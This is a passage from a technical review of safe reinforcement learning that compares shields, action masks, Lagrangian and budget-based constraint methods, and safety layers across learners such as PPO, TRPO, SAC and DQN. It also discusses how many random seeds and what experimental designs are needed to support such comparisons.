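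Giving the agent extra information and blocking its unsafe actions both helped, but blocking helped more. On the trap field, shielded REINFORCE took about 2,000 episodes to learn the task from raw observations, but learned it quickly from the belief support, which is the set of states the agent could be in. In another test there, an unshielded agent that received the observation, the belief support and the list of actions the shield would allow still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the raw observation.

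Averaged over the six environments, unshielded REINFORCE broke the safety specification in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while shielded REINFORCE never did. Carr and colleagues also tried withdrawing the shield after 1,000 episodes. When they removed it all at once, the agent had 1,867 violations during training. When they faded it out by gradually lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0, the agent had 27. How much an agent depends on a shield can therefore depend partly on how the shield is withdrawn.

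The shield improved performance less uniformly. In the task of catching a robot, DQN, double DQN, PPO and SAC all did better with the shield, but DQN and double DQN still struggled to reach the optimal policy. Carr and colleagues suggest that these two had too little data to interpret the belief support. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, an earlier version of their paper, included the heading "Shielding is more effective on some RL agents than on others". The later version dropped the heading and described the findings for REINFORCE as holding in general for the other learners.

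The learners' settings could also explain DQN's trouble. All five used a learning rate of 0.03, a hundred times the 0.0003 that Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) used to train DQN on a driving task in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*. DQN's network had one hidden layer of 100 units, PPO's had two layers, and SAC's was larger and had a memory for past observations, which is a clear advantage when the state is partly hidden. Carr and colleagues mostly kept the software library's default settings and considered it beyond the scope of their work to tune every learner. They also don't report how many training runs they did per setting. The experiment is good evidence that the shield can help each of these learners, but weak evidence about which ones it helps most.

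DQN's value estimates show how an unshielded learner handles uncertainty about its position. At one point on the trap field, the agent could be in either of two columns, and DQN valued a move south at 784, more than any other move. When only the second column was possible, DQN valued the same move at −456, because a trap lay that way. A learner that maximizes average reward will move south if the first column is likely enough, but the shield blocks the move whenever the second column is possible.

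The shield's effect depended at least as much on the environment as on the learner. On the trap field, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it reached the goal after about 47 steps on average, without learning anything. In a task where the agent had to slip past a faster robot, the shield rarely had anything to block, and it raised a random agent's success rate only from about 1% to 8%. When a rover had just 13 steps to cross a grid on limited fuel, the unshielded agent often got across by risking an empty tank, while the shielded agent kept turning back to recharge and never arrived.

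### Two learners on different tasks

Waga and colleagues developed a shield that builds its model during training, from the agent's actions and observations, instead of requiring one in advance. When two histories seem to have led to the same situation, the method merges them into one state, so if an action proved dangerous after one history, the shield also blocks it after the other. Actions with no evidence against them remain available.

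One paper on shields for agents that cannot see the whole state reports using two software libraries and two learners to demonstrate that the method is independent of the learning algorithm. But the experiments used DQN on only one of the seven tasks and PPO on the other six. The paper's table shows the results of the best policy from each run, averaged over 30 runs.

| Task | Learner | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield | Safe episodes, no shield | Safe episodes, shield |
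|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | DQN | 28.83 | 29.81 | 100% | 100% |
| Water tank | PPO | 918.89 | 921.81 | 100% | 100% |
| Grid world | PPO | 0.37 | 0.07 | 80% | 73% |
| Cliff walk | PPO | −69.13 | −65.93 | 100% | 100% |
| Taxi | PPO | −147.61 | −92.93 | 57% | 100% |
| Sidewalk | PPO | 0.93 | 0.67 | 93% | 89% |
| Car racing | PPO | 375.53 | 622.07 | 100% | 100% |

The shield's effect on task $e$ with learner $l$ can be written as

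$$\Delta_{e,l} = \mu + \alpha_e + \beta_l + \gamma_{e,l},$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect, $\alpha_e$ depends on the task, $\beta_l$ depends on the learner, and $\gamma_{e,l}$ is whatever is peculiar to the combination. DQN's only result gives the sum of all four terms for the self-driving car, and no other result helps to split that sum. The shield raised DQN's reward by about 3%. Perhaps DQN gains little from the shield, or perhaps the task leaves little to gain, since the best unshielded policies were already safe in every episode. PPO's results ranged from a gain of 66% on car racing to a loss of 81% on the grid world, so the task clearly matters a great deal.

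Thirty runs make each average more precise, but they can't separate the effect of DQN from that of the driving task or the software library, because DQN always appears with both. Waga and colleagues gave every task a discrete set of actions, so DQN could in principle have run on all seven, as in a design that tests every learner in every environment. The experiment shows that the shield can be attached to both learners, but not that it has the same effect on both.

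There is also a theoretical reason to expect the effect to differ. Like any shield built from the learner's own data, this one depends on the learner, and here the length of the learner's episodes also sets the threshold for merging histories. Two histories can merge only if they share a continuation longer than roughly

$$\frac{L_{\max} - \bar{L}}{\bar{L}},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the longest possible episode and $\bar{L}$ is the average so far, with an upper limit of 5. If episodes can last 100 steps, a learner that fails after 25 steps on average gets a threshold of 3, while one that lasts 50 steps gets a threshold of 1. The second learner's shield generalizes from less evidence, so it can block more dangers in advance but also more harmless actions. Waga and colleagues suspect that blocked harmless exploration caused the poor results on the grid world and the sidewalk. Their argument that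 the shield eventually becomes safe also assumes that the learner tries every action still available to it.

### What a mask requires of the learner's code

A guarantee can hold for every learner even when the software that provides it works with only some. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* states that its masking mode "requires a maskable RL algorithm". Its experiments used a maskable version of PPO, and ordinary PPO for the unshielded runs, on two grid worlds with five runs per setting.

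Ordinary PPO would need to apply the mask both when the agent picks an action and during the update, where it is easy to miss. Suppose the policy gives three actions a probability of 1/3 each and the mask removes one. The agent then picks each remaining action with probability 1/2. During the update, PPO compares the new probability of the chosen action with the old one. If the code leaves out the mask here, it computes 1/3 for the new probability and gets a ratio of about 0.67, although the policy hasn't changed. With PPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm then learns from the action only when it turned out better than expected. The code therefore has to store the mask with each step and apply it again in the update.

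SAC can need even more work. Carr and colleagues had to modify their library's implementation to handle discrete actions before they could mask any.

The toolkit also offers action replacement, which works with any learner but can bias what it learns. The user chooses the rule for picking the substitute action, and not every rule suits every learner. One suggested rule is to pick the safe action with the highest Q-value. DQN already estimates Q-values, but PPO's value function estimates only the values of states, so a PPO user would have to train another network or choose a different rule.

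The toolkit relies on a function that translates the current observation into a full state of the safety model, which leaves more work to the user when an agent sees only part of the state. In the corridor, every cell except the trap looks the same, so a single observation is not enough to determine the full state, and a developer would have to add the belief support separately.

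## Constraint methods on Safety Gym and its successors

Unlike shields and filters, which change the agent's actions, constraint methods change its training objective. The environment assigns a cost to each unsafe event, and the agent is trained to keep its average cost below a limit.

Researchers compare these methods mostly on Safety Gym and its successors. The results cover PPO and its close relatives in detail, SAC and TD3 much less, and standard DQN not at all.

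### Robots, hazards and a cost limit

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. It has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which steers with two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. It must also avoid hazards (areas to keep out of), fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty make 18 environments. The software rearranges the objects at random at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing one route.

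The agent receives a reward for progress on the task and, separately, a cost for unsafe events. In the goal-reaching tasks, for example, touching a hazard adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues prefer this to subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward, because nobody can tell before training which penalty weight will give the desired level of safety. A separate cost may also carry over between tasks, since a robot should avoid hitting people whatever it is building. They recommend reporting the finished policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost over all of training.

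*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite and added more robots and tasks. In the new circle tasks, the robot gets more reward for moving along a circle but must not cross the walls that cut off the circle on two sides. In the velocity tasks, simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots get more reward for moving faster but incur a cost for breaking a speed limit. The standard cost limit is an average of 25 per episode.

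The second level of difficulty has more hazards. When the Car robot had to reach goals, ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost, earned a reward of about 32 on both levels, but its average cost rose from 59 on the first to 216 on the second. Reward alone is therefore a poor measure of performance on these tasks.

### A penalty whose weight adjusts itself

The most common constraint method is the Lagrangian method, named after a standard technique for optimizing one quantity while limiting another. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ over an episode, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost, and $d$ the limit. The aim is to make $J_R$ as large as possible while keeping $J_C \le d$. The method combines the two in one expression,

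$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,[\,J_C(\pi) - d\,], \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. Training changes the policy to raise $L$, and changes the multiplier to lower it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,[\,\hat J_C - d\,]\big).$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the current estimate of the average cost and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Suppose the limit is 25, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the policy's average cost is 45, $\lambda$ rises to 0.7, so unsafe events weigh more heavily in training. If the cost then drops to 15, $\lambda$ falls to 0.6.

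The designer has to choose the multiplier's starting value and learning rate instead of a penalty weight. Ji and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to both. A high learning rate makes the multiplier overshoot, so the cost swings above and below the limit, while with a low one the agent takes a long time to become safe.

Adding the multiplier to a learner takes a second value function, which estimates future cost, and one change to the policy update:

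- PPO estimates how much better each action was than expected, $\hat A_R$. The Lagrangian version also estimates how much more costly the action was than expected, $\hat A_C$, and uses $\hat A_R - \lambda \hat A_C$ in its place. The clipping of probability ratios stays the same.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is PPO's predecessor. It restricts each update with an explicit bound on how far the new policy may differ from the old one. The Lagrangian version puts the same combination into the objective and keeps the bound.
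- SAC trains a second critic for cost, $Q_C$, alongside the reward critic $Q_R$. The actor then maximizes the average of $Q_R(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - \lambda Q_C(s,a)$, where the middle term is SAC's usual entropy bonus.

The multiplier can therefore be added to PPO, TRPO and SAC. But PPO and TRPO can estimate the current cost from episodes that the current policy has just completed, while SAC learns from stored data collected under earlier policies. In the version of SAC in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), both the policy and the multiplier depend on the cost critic's estimate, so an error in that estimate affects both.

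### PPO and TRPO with the same multiplier

Ji and colleagues ran both Lagrangian versions with the same limit, the same starting value for the multiplier and the same learning rate for it. To compare results across tasks, they divide a method's reward by the reward of ordinary PPO, and its cost by the limit:

$$\bar J^R = \frac{J_R(\text{method})}{J_R(\text{PPO})}, \qquad \bar J^C = \frac{J_C(\text{method})}{25}.$$

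A method meets the limit if $\bar J^C$ is at most 1. Reading only one of the two scores can be badly misleading. With a model racing car on the easier goal task, TRPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 13.40 to PPO's 11.29, a reward score of 1.19. CPO (constrained policy optimization), which builds the cost limit into each of TRPO's updates, earned 13.30, a score of 1.18. But TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 19.20, a score of 0.77, while CPO's was 64.50, a score of 2.58. When Doggo had to reach goals, PPO-Lagrangian had zero cost because the robot did almost nothing, and its reward score was 0.05.

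The table shows both scores on a selection of tasks, all at the easier level where there are levels.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward | TRPO-Lagrangian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.69 | 2.77 |
| Ant, circle | 0.79 | 2.56 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| Point, goal | 0.47 | 1.50 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Racecar, goal | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.77 |
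| Ant, velocity | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Humanoid, velocity | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2.38 |

On the 20 navigation tasks at this level, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on 14 and TRPO-Lagrangian on 8. TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward on 12 of the 20. On the six velocity tasks, the rewards were much closer, and PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on five and TRPO-Lagrangian on four. Ji and colleagues write that every constraint method stayed within the limit on the velocity tasks, but their table shows exceptions, including a cost of almost 60 for TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid.

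So the same multiplier gave a more cautious agent with PPO than with TRPO, at least on the navigation tasks. It is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from the multiplier, because the reward scores are all divided by PPO's reward and the comparison has no unconstrained TRPO. Some of TRPO-Lagrangian's scores are well above 1, which suggests that TRPO may be better than PPO at those tasks. A fair test would compare the change from PPO to PPO-Lagrangian with the change from TRPO to TRPO-Lagrangian. The tables also give averages without a measure of spread, so some of the gaps may be due to chance.

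Whether a method meets its cost limit can also depend on the software library. For Point on the goal task, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost score of 1.50 in the library released with Safety-Gymnasium, above the limit, and 0.77 in the one released with Safety Gym, below it. Results also differ widely between libraries when there are no constraints. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports average rewards of about 4,296, 2,607 and 1,781 for ordinary PPO on the ant velocity task in three libraries. The result of comparing constrained PPO from one library with constrained SAC from another could therefore easily reflect differences between the libraries more than differences between the learning algorithms.

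### Why off-policy learners underestimate cost

OmniSafe includes Lagrangian versions of SAC, TD3 and TD3's predecessor, DDPG, so off-policy learners are easy to run with a multiplier, but the results are often poor. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that SAC with a multiplier severely underestimated its future cost and often broke the constraint.

The cause is the reverse of the problem that led to TD3, in which a learner that picks the action with the highest estimated reward tends to pick actions whose reward it has overestimated. When the multiplier is above zero, the learner also favours actions with a low estimated cost, so it tends to pick actions whose cost it has underestimated. The critic then uses those low estimates as targets for other states, and the error builds up. Old data makes this worse because the critic has to estimate the cost of actions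 that the data may hardly cover.

A small calculation shows how large the error can get. Suppose every action costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the true discounted cost is 10 in every state. There are always two actions, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 2 above or 2 below its average estimate $E$. If the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, it gets a low one three times out of four, so the chosen estimate averages $E - 1$. The critic's average then settles where

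$$E = 1 + 0.9\,(E - 1),$$

which gives $E = 1$. The critic puts the cost at a tenth of its true value. If the limit on the discounted cost is 5 and the multiplier follows the critic, it will fall to zero while the true cost is twice the limit.

For costs, the equivalent of TD3's remedy is to train two critics and use the higher estimate, but this may not be enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that bias in the cost critic prevented an off-policy learner from finding safe policies, and that the remedies from the TD3 paper did not solve the problem. Adjusting the multiplier using costs measured in fresh episodes with the current policy did work, and PPO and TRPO can do this anyway. The paper attributes the bias partly to the robot's limited view of its surroundings, so the problem may be milder in tasks where the agent observes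 the full state.

Other fixes change the critic. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* trains several cost critics and uses a cautious estimate that rises when they disagree. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds a cost based on a memory of earlier dangers. It compared its estimates with the average cost of 1,000 real episodes, and their bias was close to zero, closer than that of a TD3-style cost critic.

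With enough changes, SAC can do well. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) had the lowest cost on 7 of 10 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with competitive rewards. But it replaces SAC's reward critics with a group trained by a different optimizer, estimates the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and bases the multiplier on the worst outcomes. The result is encouraging for off-policy learning, but it doesn't support the idea that one constraint method works unchanged with any learner.

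### Sauté RL and the remaining budget

A method that doesn't modify the learning algorithm would avoid much of this work. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) propose one in *Sauté RL* (short for "safety augmented"), and claim that "any RL algorithm can be 'Sautéed'". Their code wraps the environment and changes the agent's observations and rewards. Unlike a shield, it doesn't change the agent's actions.

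Each episode starts with a safety budget $d$, and every unsafe event uses up some of it. The wrapper adds the remaining share of the budget, $z_t$, to the state. In the experiments, it follows the rule

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{c_t}{d}, \qquad z_0 = 1,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. The learner gets the normal reward while $z_t$ is zero or more. Once the budget has run out, it gets $-n$ on every remaining step, where $n$ is a fixed penalty. With a budget of 30, an agent that has run up a cost of 24 has $z_t = 0.2$. If a shortcut through a hazard would cost another 10, the agent should now take the long way round, although the shortcut would have been acceptable at the start of the episode. A policy that can't observe the remaining budget has no way to make that distinction.

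Sootla and colleagues prove that, as $n$ grows, the best achievable values approach those of a problem with an infinite penalty. If that problem has a solution with finite penalties, the solution stays within the budget with probability 1, whereas the Lagrangian method only limits the average. The proof is about optimal policies and doesn't guarantee that PPO or SAC will find one. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

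The main test of generality used a pendulum that the agent had to swing upright, with a budget of 30 and five seeds per learner. After training with the wrapper, PPO, TRPO and SAC all stayed within the budget in every test episode. Their Lagrangian versions and CPO each exceeded it in some episodes. SAC performed best overall of the three wrapped learners, but its networks had 256 units per layer, compared with 64 for PPO and TRPO. With 64 units, SAC performed worse but was still safer with the wrapper than with a Lagrange multiplier.

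Sootla and colleagues also tried two learners that build a model of the environment. MBPO (model-based policy optimization) uses its model to produce extra training data for a policy. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) has no policy network and uses its model to plan at each step. Both stayed within the budget but lost some performance. This is fairly strong evidence that Sauté RL can make very different learners safe, although it all comes from one simple task.

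After that, all the experiments used TRPO and methods based on it. Sootla and colleagues explain that the gap in performance between the wrapped and Lagrangian versions was smaller for TRPO than for PPO or SAC, and that they wanted a fair comparison with CPO. This is a reasonable way to study the wrapper, but it leaves out PPO and SAC, the two learners whose performance the wrapper reduced most. A test of generality would need to find out whether that loss grows on harder tasks. OmniSafe later included Sauté RL for PPO and TRPO but not for its off-policy learners.

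The Safety Gym experiment tested the wrapper on the Point robot, which had to reach a goal near a dangerous area with a budget of 20.

| Method | Reward | Average cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2.89 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 |
| TRPO with Sauté RL | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

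TRPO-Lagrangian kept its average cost below 20, as required, but at least one episode in ten had a cost of 52 or more. The average stayed low because many safe episodes offset a few very unsafe ones. With Sauté RL, at least 99% of episodes had zero cost, though the reward was slightly lower.

The comparison is less even than it looks. Sootla and colleagues set the budget close to the average cost of ordinary TRPO, so the Lagrangian method had almost nothing to correct. They also tuned the wrapped learner's settings on this task but left the other learners at their defaults. They kept the dangerous area in a fixed place, whereas the original suite uses random layouts.

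They also mention that Safety Gym keeps the reward at each step close to zero, which suits TRPO and PPO but makes it harder to add a method that changes the reward. This matters for every test on the suite, because a suite built around two learners may make other learners, and methods designed for them, look worse than they are.

### A cost limit of zero

In many applications, even one collision is unacceptable. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) therefore sets the limit to zero and tests ten existing constraint methods on the harder level of Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds and 20 million steps per run. It reports the share of episodes without a violation and a "safe reward", which counts the reward of any unsafe episode as zero.

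With $d = 0$, the multiplier in the Lagrangian method can never fall, because costs are never negative and the update becomes $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta \hat J_C$. An unsafe period early in training therefore leaves the multiplier high permanently. A low starting value can permit unsafe behavior for a long time, and a high one can make the agent permanently too cautious.

CPO has a different problem. Whenever its policy breaks the limit, it devotes the whole update to reducing cost. Suppose a reward lies beyond a narrow bridge, and an untrained agent often falls off. The fastest way to reduce cost is to avoid the bridge, so the agent may never learn to cross it safely. SB-TRPO, the new method, requires each update to achieve only part of the largest possible cost reduction (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward.

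This table gives the safe reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes without a violation.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 7.5 (86%) | 11 (81%) | 0.96 (99%) | 7.5 (99%) |
| Point, goal | 1.3 (47%) | 0.09 (79%) | −1.3 (86%) | 1.6 (68%) |
| Car, goal | 1.2 (45%) | 0.23 (75%) | −0.73 (82%) | 1.4 (66%) |
| Hopper, velocity | 510 (58%) | 72 (60%) | 880 (100%) | 860 (100%) |

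SB-TRPO had the best balance, but it still broke the rules in about a third of the goal-reaching episodes. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the agent is in use. The comparison also somewhat favours their method, because they chose the 75% after trying several values, while the other methods kept default settings from a library whose standard limit is 25.

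PPO and TRPO again responded differently to the same multiplier. On the two goal tasks, PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward but was safe in fewer than half its episodes, while TRPO-Lagrangian was safer but achieved almost nothing. In Ji and colleagues' results for Car on the same harder goal task with a limit of 25, TRPO-Lagrangian earned more and had the higher cost, 47 against 17. With the limit at zero, PPO-Lagrangian had the higher average cost, 54 against 16. PPO-Lagrangian's higher cost under the stricter limit is odd, and the two studies may differ in other ways. But the Lagrangian method was not consistently more cautious with one learner than with the other across the two studies.

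Wagner and colleagues also reran some methods with a limit of 15. CPO's share of safe episodes on the circle task fell from 99% to 54%, though its safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3. On the swimmer velocity task, TRPO-Lagrangian had no safe episodes left. A policy can meet an average limit by breaking the speed limit a little in every episode, so results at a limit of 25 or 15 don't indicate how a method would do if every violation counted.

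### Which learners the suites leave out

Every robot in these suites needs continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, so standard DQN can't control them. A Lagrangian DQN could pick the action with the highest $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$, but testing it would require a discrete version of each task. All 16 algorithms in the library that came with Safety-Gymnasium are on-policy, as are those that Wagner and colleagues compared.

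That limits the practical value of the results as well as their generality. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) criticizes the original Safety Gym code because its on-policy methods need tens of millions of steps. Few people could let a physical robot make mistakes for that long. Off-policy learners are attractive mainly because they can learn from fewer steps.

One later suite, *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), does test safety layers, but only around a single learner. It builds eight algorithms on TRPO and runs them on tasks with robots that include a drone, robot arms and a four-legged ant. Using the same learner throughout isolates the effect of each safety method, which is the right design for choosing a method to use with TRPO, but it can't show whether the same choice would be right for SAC.

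Their simpler safety layer is a learned version of action projection. It assumes that the next cost is roughly the latest cost $c$ plus a linear function of the action, and solves

$$\min_{a}\ \tfrac12 \lVert a - a_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + g(s)^\top a \le d,$$

where $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed action and a neural network supplies $g(s)$. For a single motor with $c = 0.2$, $g = 0.5$ and a limit of 0.3, the layer allows actions up to 0.2, so it would reduce a proposal of 0.8 to 0.2. The second layer learns an estimate of all future cost and moves the action step by step in the direction that lowers it.

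GUARD sets the target cost to zero and reports rewards and costs relative to ordinary TRPO. It caps the reward score at 1, so improvements over TRPO don't show. A cost score of 0.6 means 40% less cost than TRPO, but it doesn't show whether the agent was acceptably safe. For example, CPO's cost of 64.50 with the racing car looks like a success at 0.61 of ordinary PPO's cost, but it is 2.58 times the limit.

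Zhao and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how well the layers did. In their overview, the layers reduce cost more than CPO and the Lagrangian method. In their later comparison by type of method, the layers are the least safe of the three groups. Differences between robots explain part of this conflict. The linear layer was very effective on the drone and the three-jointed arm, but it caused much higher costs on the ant, whose movements a linear function describes poorly.

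The layers also depend on TRPO for their training data. TRPO runs without any constraint for the first third of training, and the data from this phase trains the cost model that the layers use. Like other filters learned from data, the layers could therefore turn out differently with SAC. Zhao and colleagues leave off-policy learners to future work.

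## Random seeds and the number of runs a comparison needs

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Although the groups differed only by chance, a significance test averaged over training gave p = 0.0016, which means that chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 600 experiments.

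Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues had already reported the same experiment in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017). On Hopper, a one-legged robot, their two groups did not clearly differ (p = 0.18), so the size of the problem depends on the task. They also point to published code that searches for the best random seed. A developer who searched this way only for the runs with a safety layer could make a useless layer look helpful.

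Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one split with a large gap doesn't show how often such gaps occur. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured this with 42 runs of DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. They repeatedly drew two groups from the 42 runs and counted how often a test declared the groups different. All the runs used the same algorithm, so any declared difference was an error, which should have happened 5% of the time. With five runs per group, one common test was wrong about 10% of the time, and Welch's t-test slightly more than 5%.

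### Enough runs to detect a difference

Small experiments also miss real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore differently. In a pilot with five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but Welch's t-test found no significant difference. They calculated that if the true gap was as large as in the pilot, five runs per version would miss it 51% of the time, and ten runs 19% of the time. With ten runs each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

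A standard formula gives the number of runs $n$ that each of two groups needs:

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. For language models trained with reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the standard deviation at about 5 percentage points, so detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per group, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

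The formula requires a value for $\sigma$, which a small pilot tends to underestimate. In an example by Colas and colleagues, an experiment that needed 17 runs per group seemed to need only 7 because a pilot of five runs happened to give a low estimate. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and then more runs in the experiment than the formula prescribes.

Safety experiments seldom have that many runs. The studies in earlier sections used from one seed (Haroon and colleagues' comparison of PPO and SAC) to 30 runs (the shield that learns its model during training), and most used between three and ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed an anecdote. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) describes 5 to 20 runs as standard for reinforcement learning in general. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) used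 two to ten seeds per setting and notes that, on its racing task, reruns with identical settings can diverge substantially.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements of how the number of seeds affects uncertainty in safe reinforcement learning. Their paper, *CRAX*, introduces a fast benchmark modelled partly on Safety-Gymnasium. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the average. The interval was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

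They conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and use ten in their main experiments. That is reasonable for telling a good method from a useless one, but a margin of 22% is wider than many of the differences between safety layers in the earlier sections. On the hardest tasks, the margin was about 30% even with 20 seeds, because some runs failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree.

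### Averages that hide failed runs

Many learners either solve a task or fail at it, so an average over both kinds of run describes no actual run. In Mountain Car, a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports that each run of its new learner either solved this task with a score of about −130 or failed with exactly −200. Three seeds averaged −178.6 because two of them failed, while ten seeds averaged −144.9, with eight successes. If one run in five fails, a sample of three contains two or more failures about one time in ten.

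A comparison with few runs can easily miss rare failures. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) found in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that about 5% of DQN runs on a simple navigation task did extremely badly. A set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including none of these failures ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), in which case the results look better and more consistent than they should. On this task, about 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately. Patterson and colleagues advise that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 may be too few when the results are heavily skewed.

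In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied five learners on 26 Atari games with 100 runs each. Most published results on these games came from three or five runs. Researchers usually compared learners by their median score across games, but they needed 50 to 100 runs to settle such a comparison.

Few researchers have the resources for that, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. They calculate its confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from each game's existing runs, allowing repeats, and recording how much the interquartile mean varies. Ten runs per game gave reliable intervals, but that is 260 results in total. For a single task, Colas and colleagues advise against bootstrapping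 with fewer than 20 runs.

The interquartile mean is a poor choice for judging safety. With eight runs on one task, it drops the worst two, so a layer that failed completely in a quarter of its training runs would get a perfect score. Patterson and colleagues make a similar objection for DQN. On one task, a few of its agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode, and dropping those agents would hide a fault in the algorithm. Leike and colleagues drop the worst quarter of runs on the gridworlds, which has the same drawback.

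### Test episodes are not training runs

Testing a trained agent takes little compute, so papers often report hundreds of test episodes from a few training runs. In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues trained learners with ten seeds per Atari game and tested each trained agent for 100 episodes. Agents' scores varied widely between episodes. A2C averaged 2,425 on Q\*bert, but few episodes ended near that score. On Space Invaders, agents trained with different seeds fell into two distinct groups.

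More test episodes reduce only the first kind of variation. If each of $n$ trained agents plays $m$ episodes, the standard error of the overall average satisfies

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{nm}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 20 between runs and 50 between episodes within a run. Ten runs with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 6.5. Using ten times as many episodes per run lowers it only to 6.3, while doubling the number of runs lowers it to 4.6. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) states that test prompts for language models are also repeated measurements of one trained model and can't replace new training runs.

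The number of environments also limits what a comparison can show. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares a network with memory to one without, concludes that claims about new maps require more test maps, not more seeds. Similarly, running a thousand seeds on the cart task would provide little evidence about how a layer works on a drone.

### Every learner with and without the layer

To find out whether a layer's effect depends on the learner, an experimenter has to measure that effect separately for each learner. In a crossed design, every learner trains both with and without the layer, in every environment. Let $\bar{x}_{l,1}$ be learner $l$'s average score with the layer in a given environment, and $\bar{x}_{l,0}$ its average without. The layer's effect on that learner is

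$$\Delta_l = \bar{x}_{l,1} - \bar{x}_{l,0},$$

and the interaction between two learners is the difference between their effects, such as $\Delta_{\text{PPO}} - \Delta_{\text{SAC}}$. Comparing PPO and SAC only with the layer on is not enough, because one of them may simply be better at the task.

Suppose each combination has ten seeds and a standard deviation of 20, and the results are as follows.

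| Learner | Without the layer | With the layer | Effect | 95% interval for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 95 | −5 | −23 to 13 |
| SAC | 100 | 70 | −30 | −48 to −12 |

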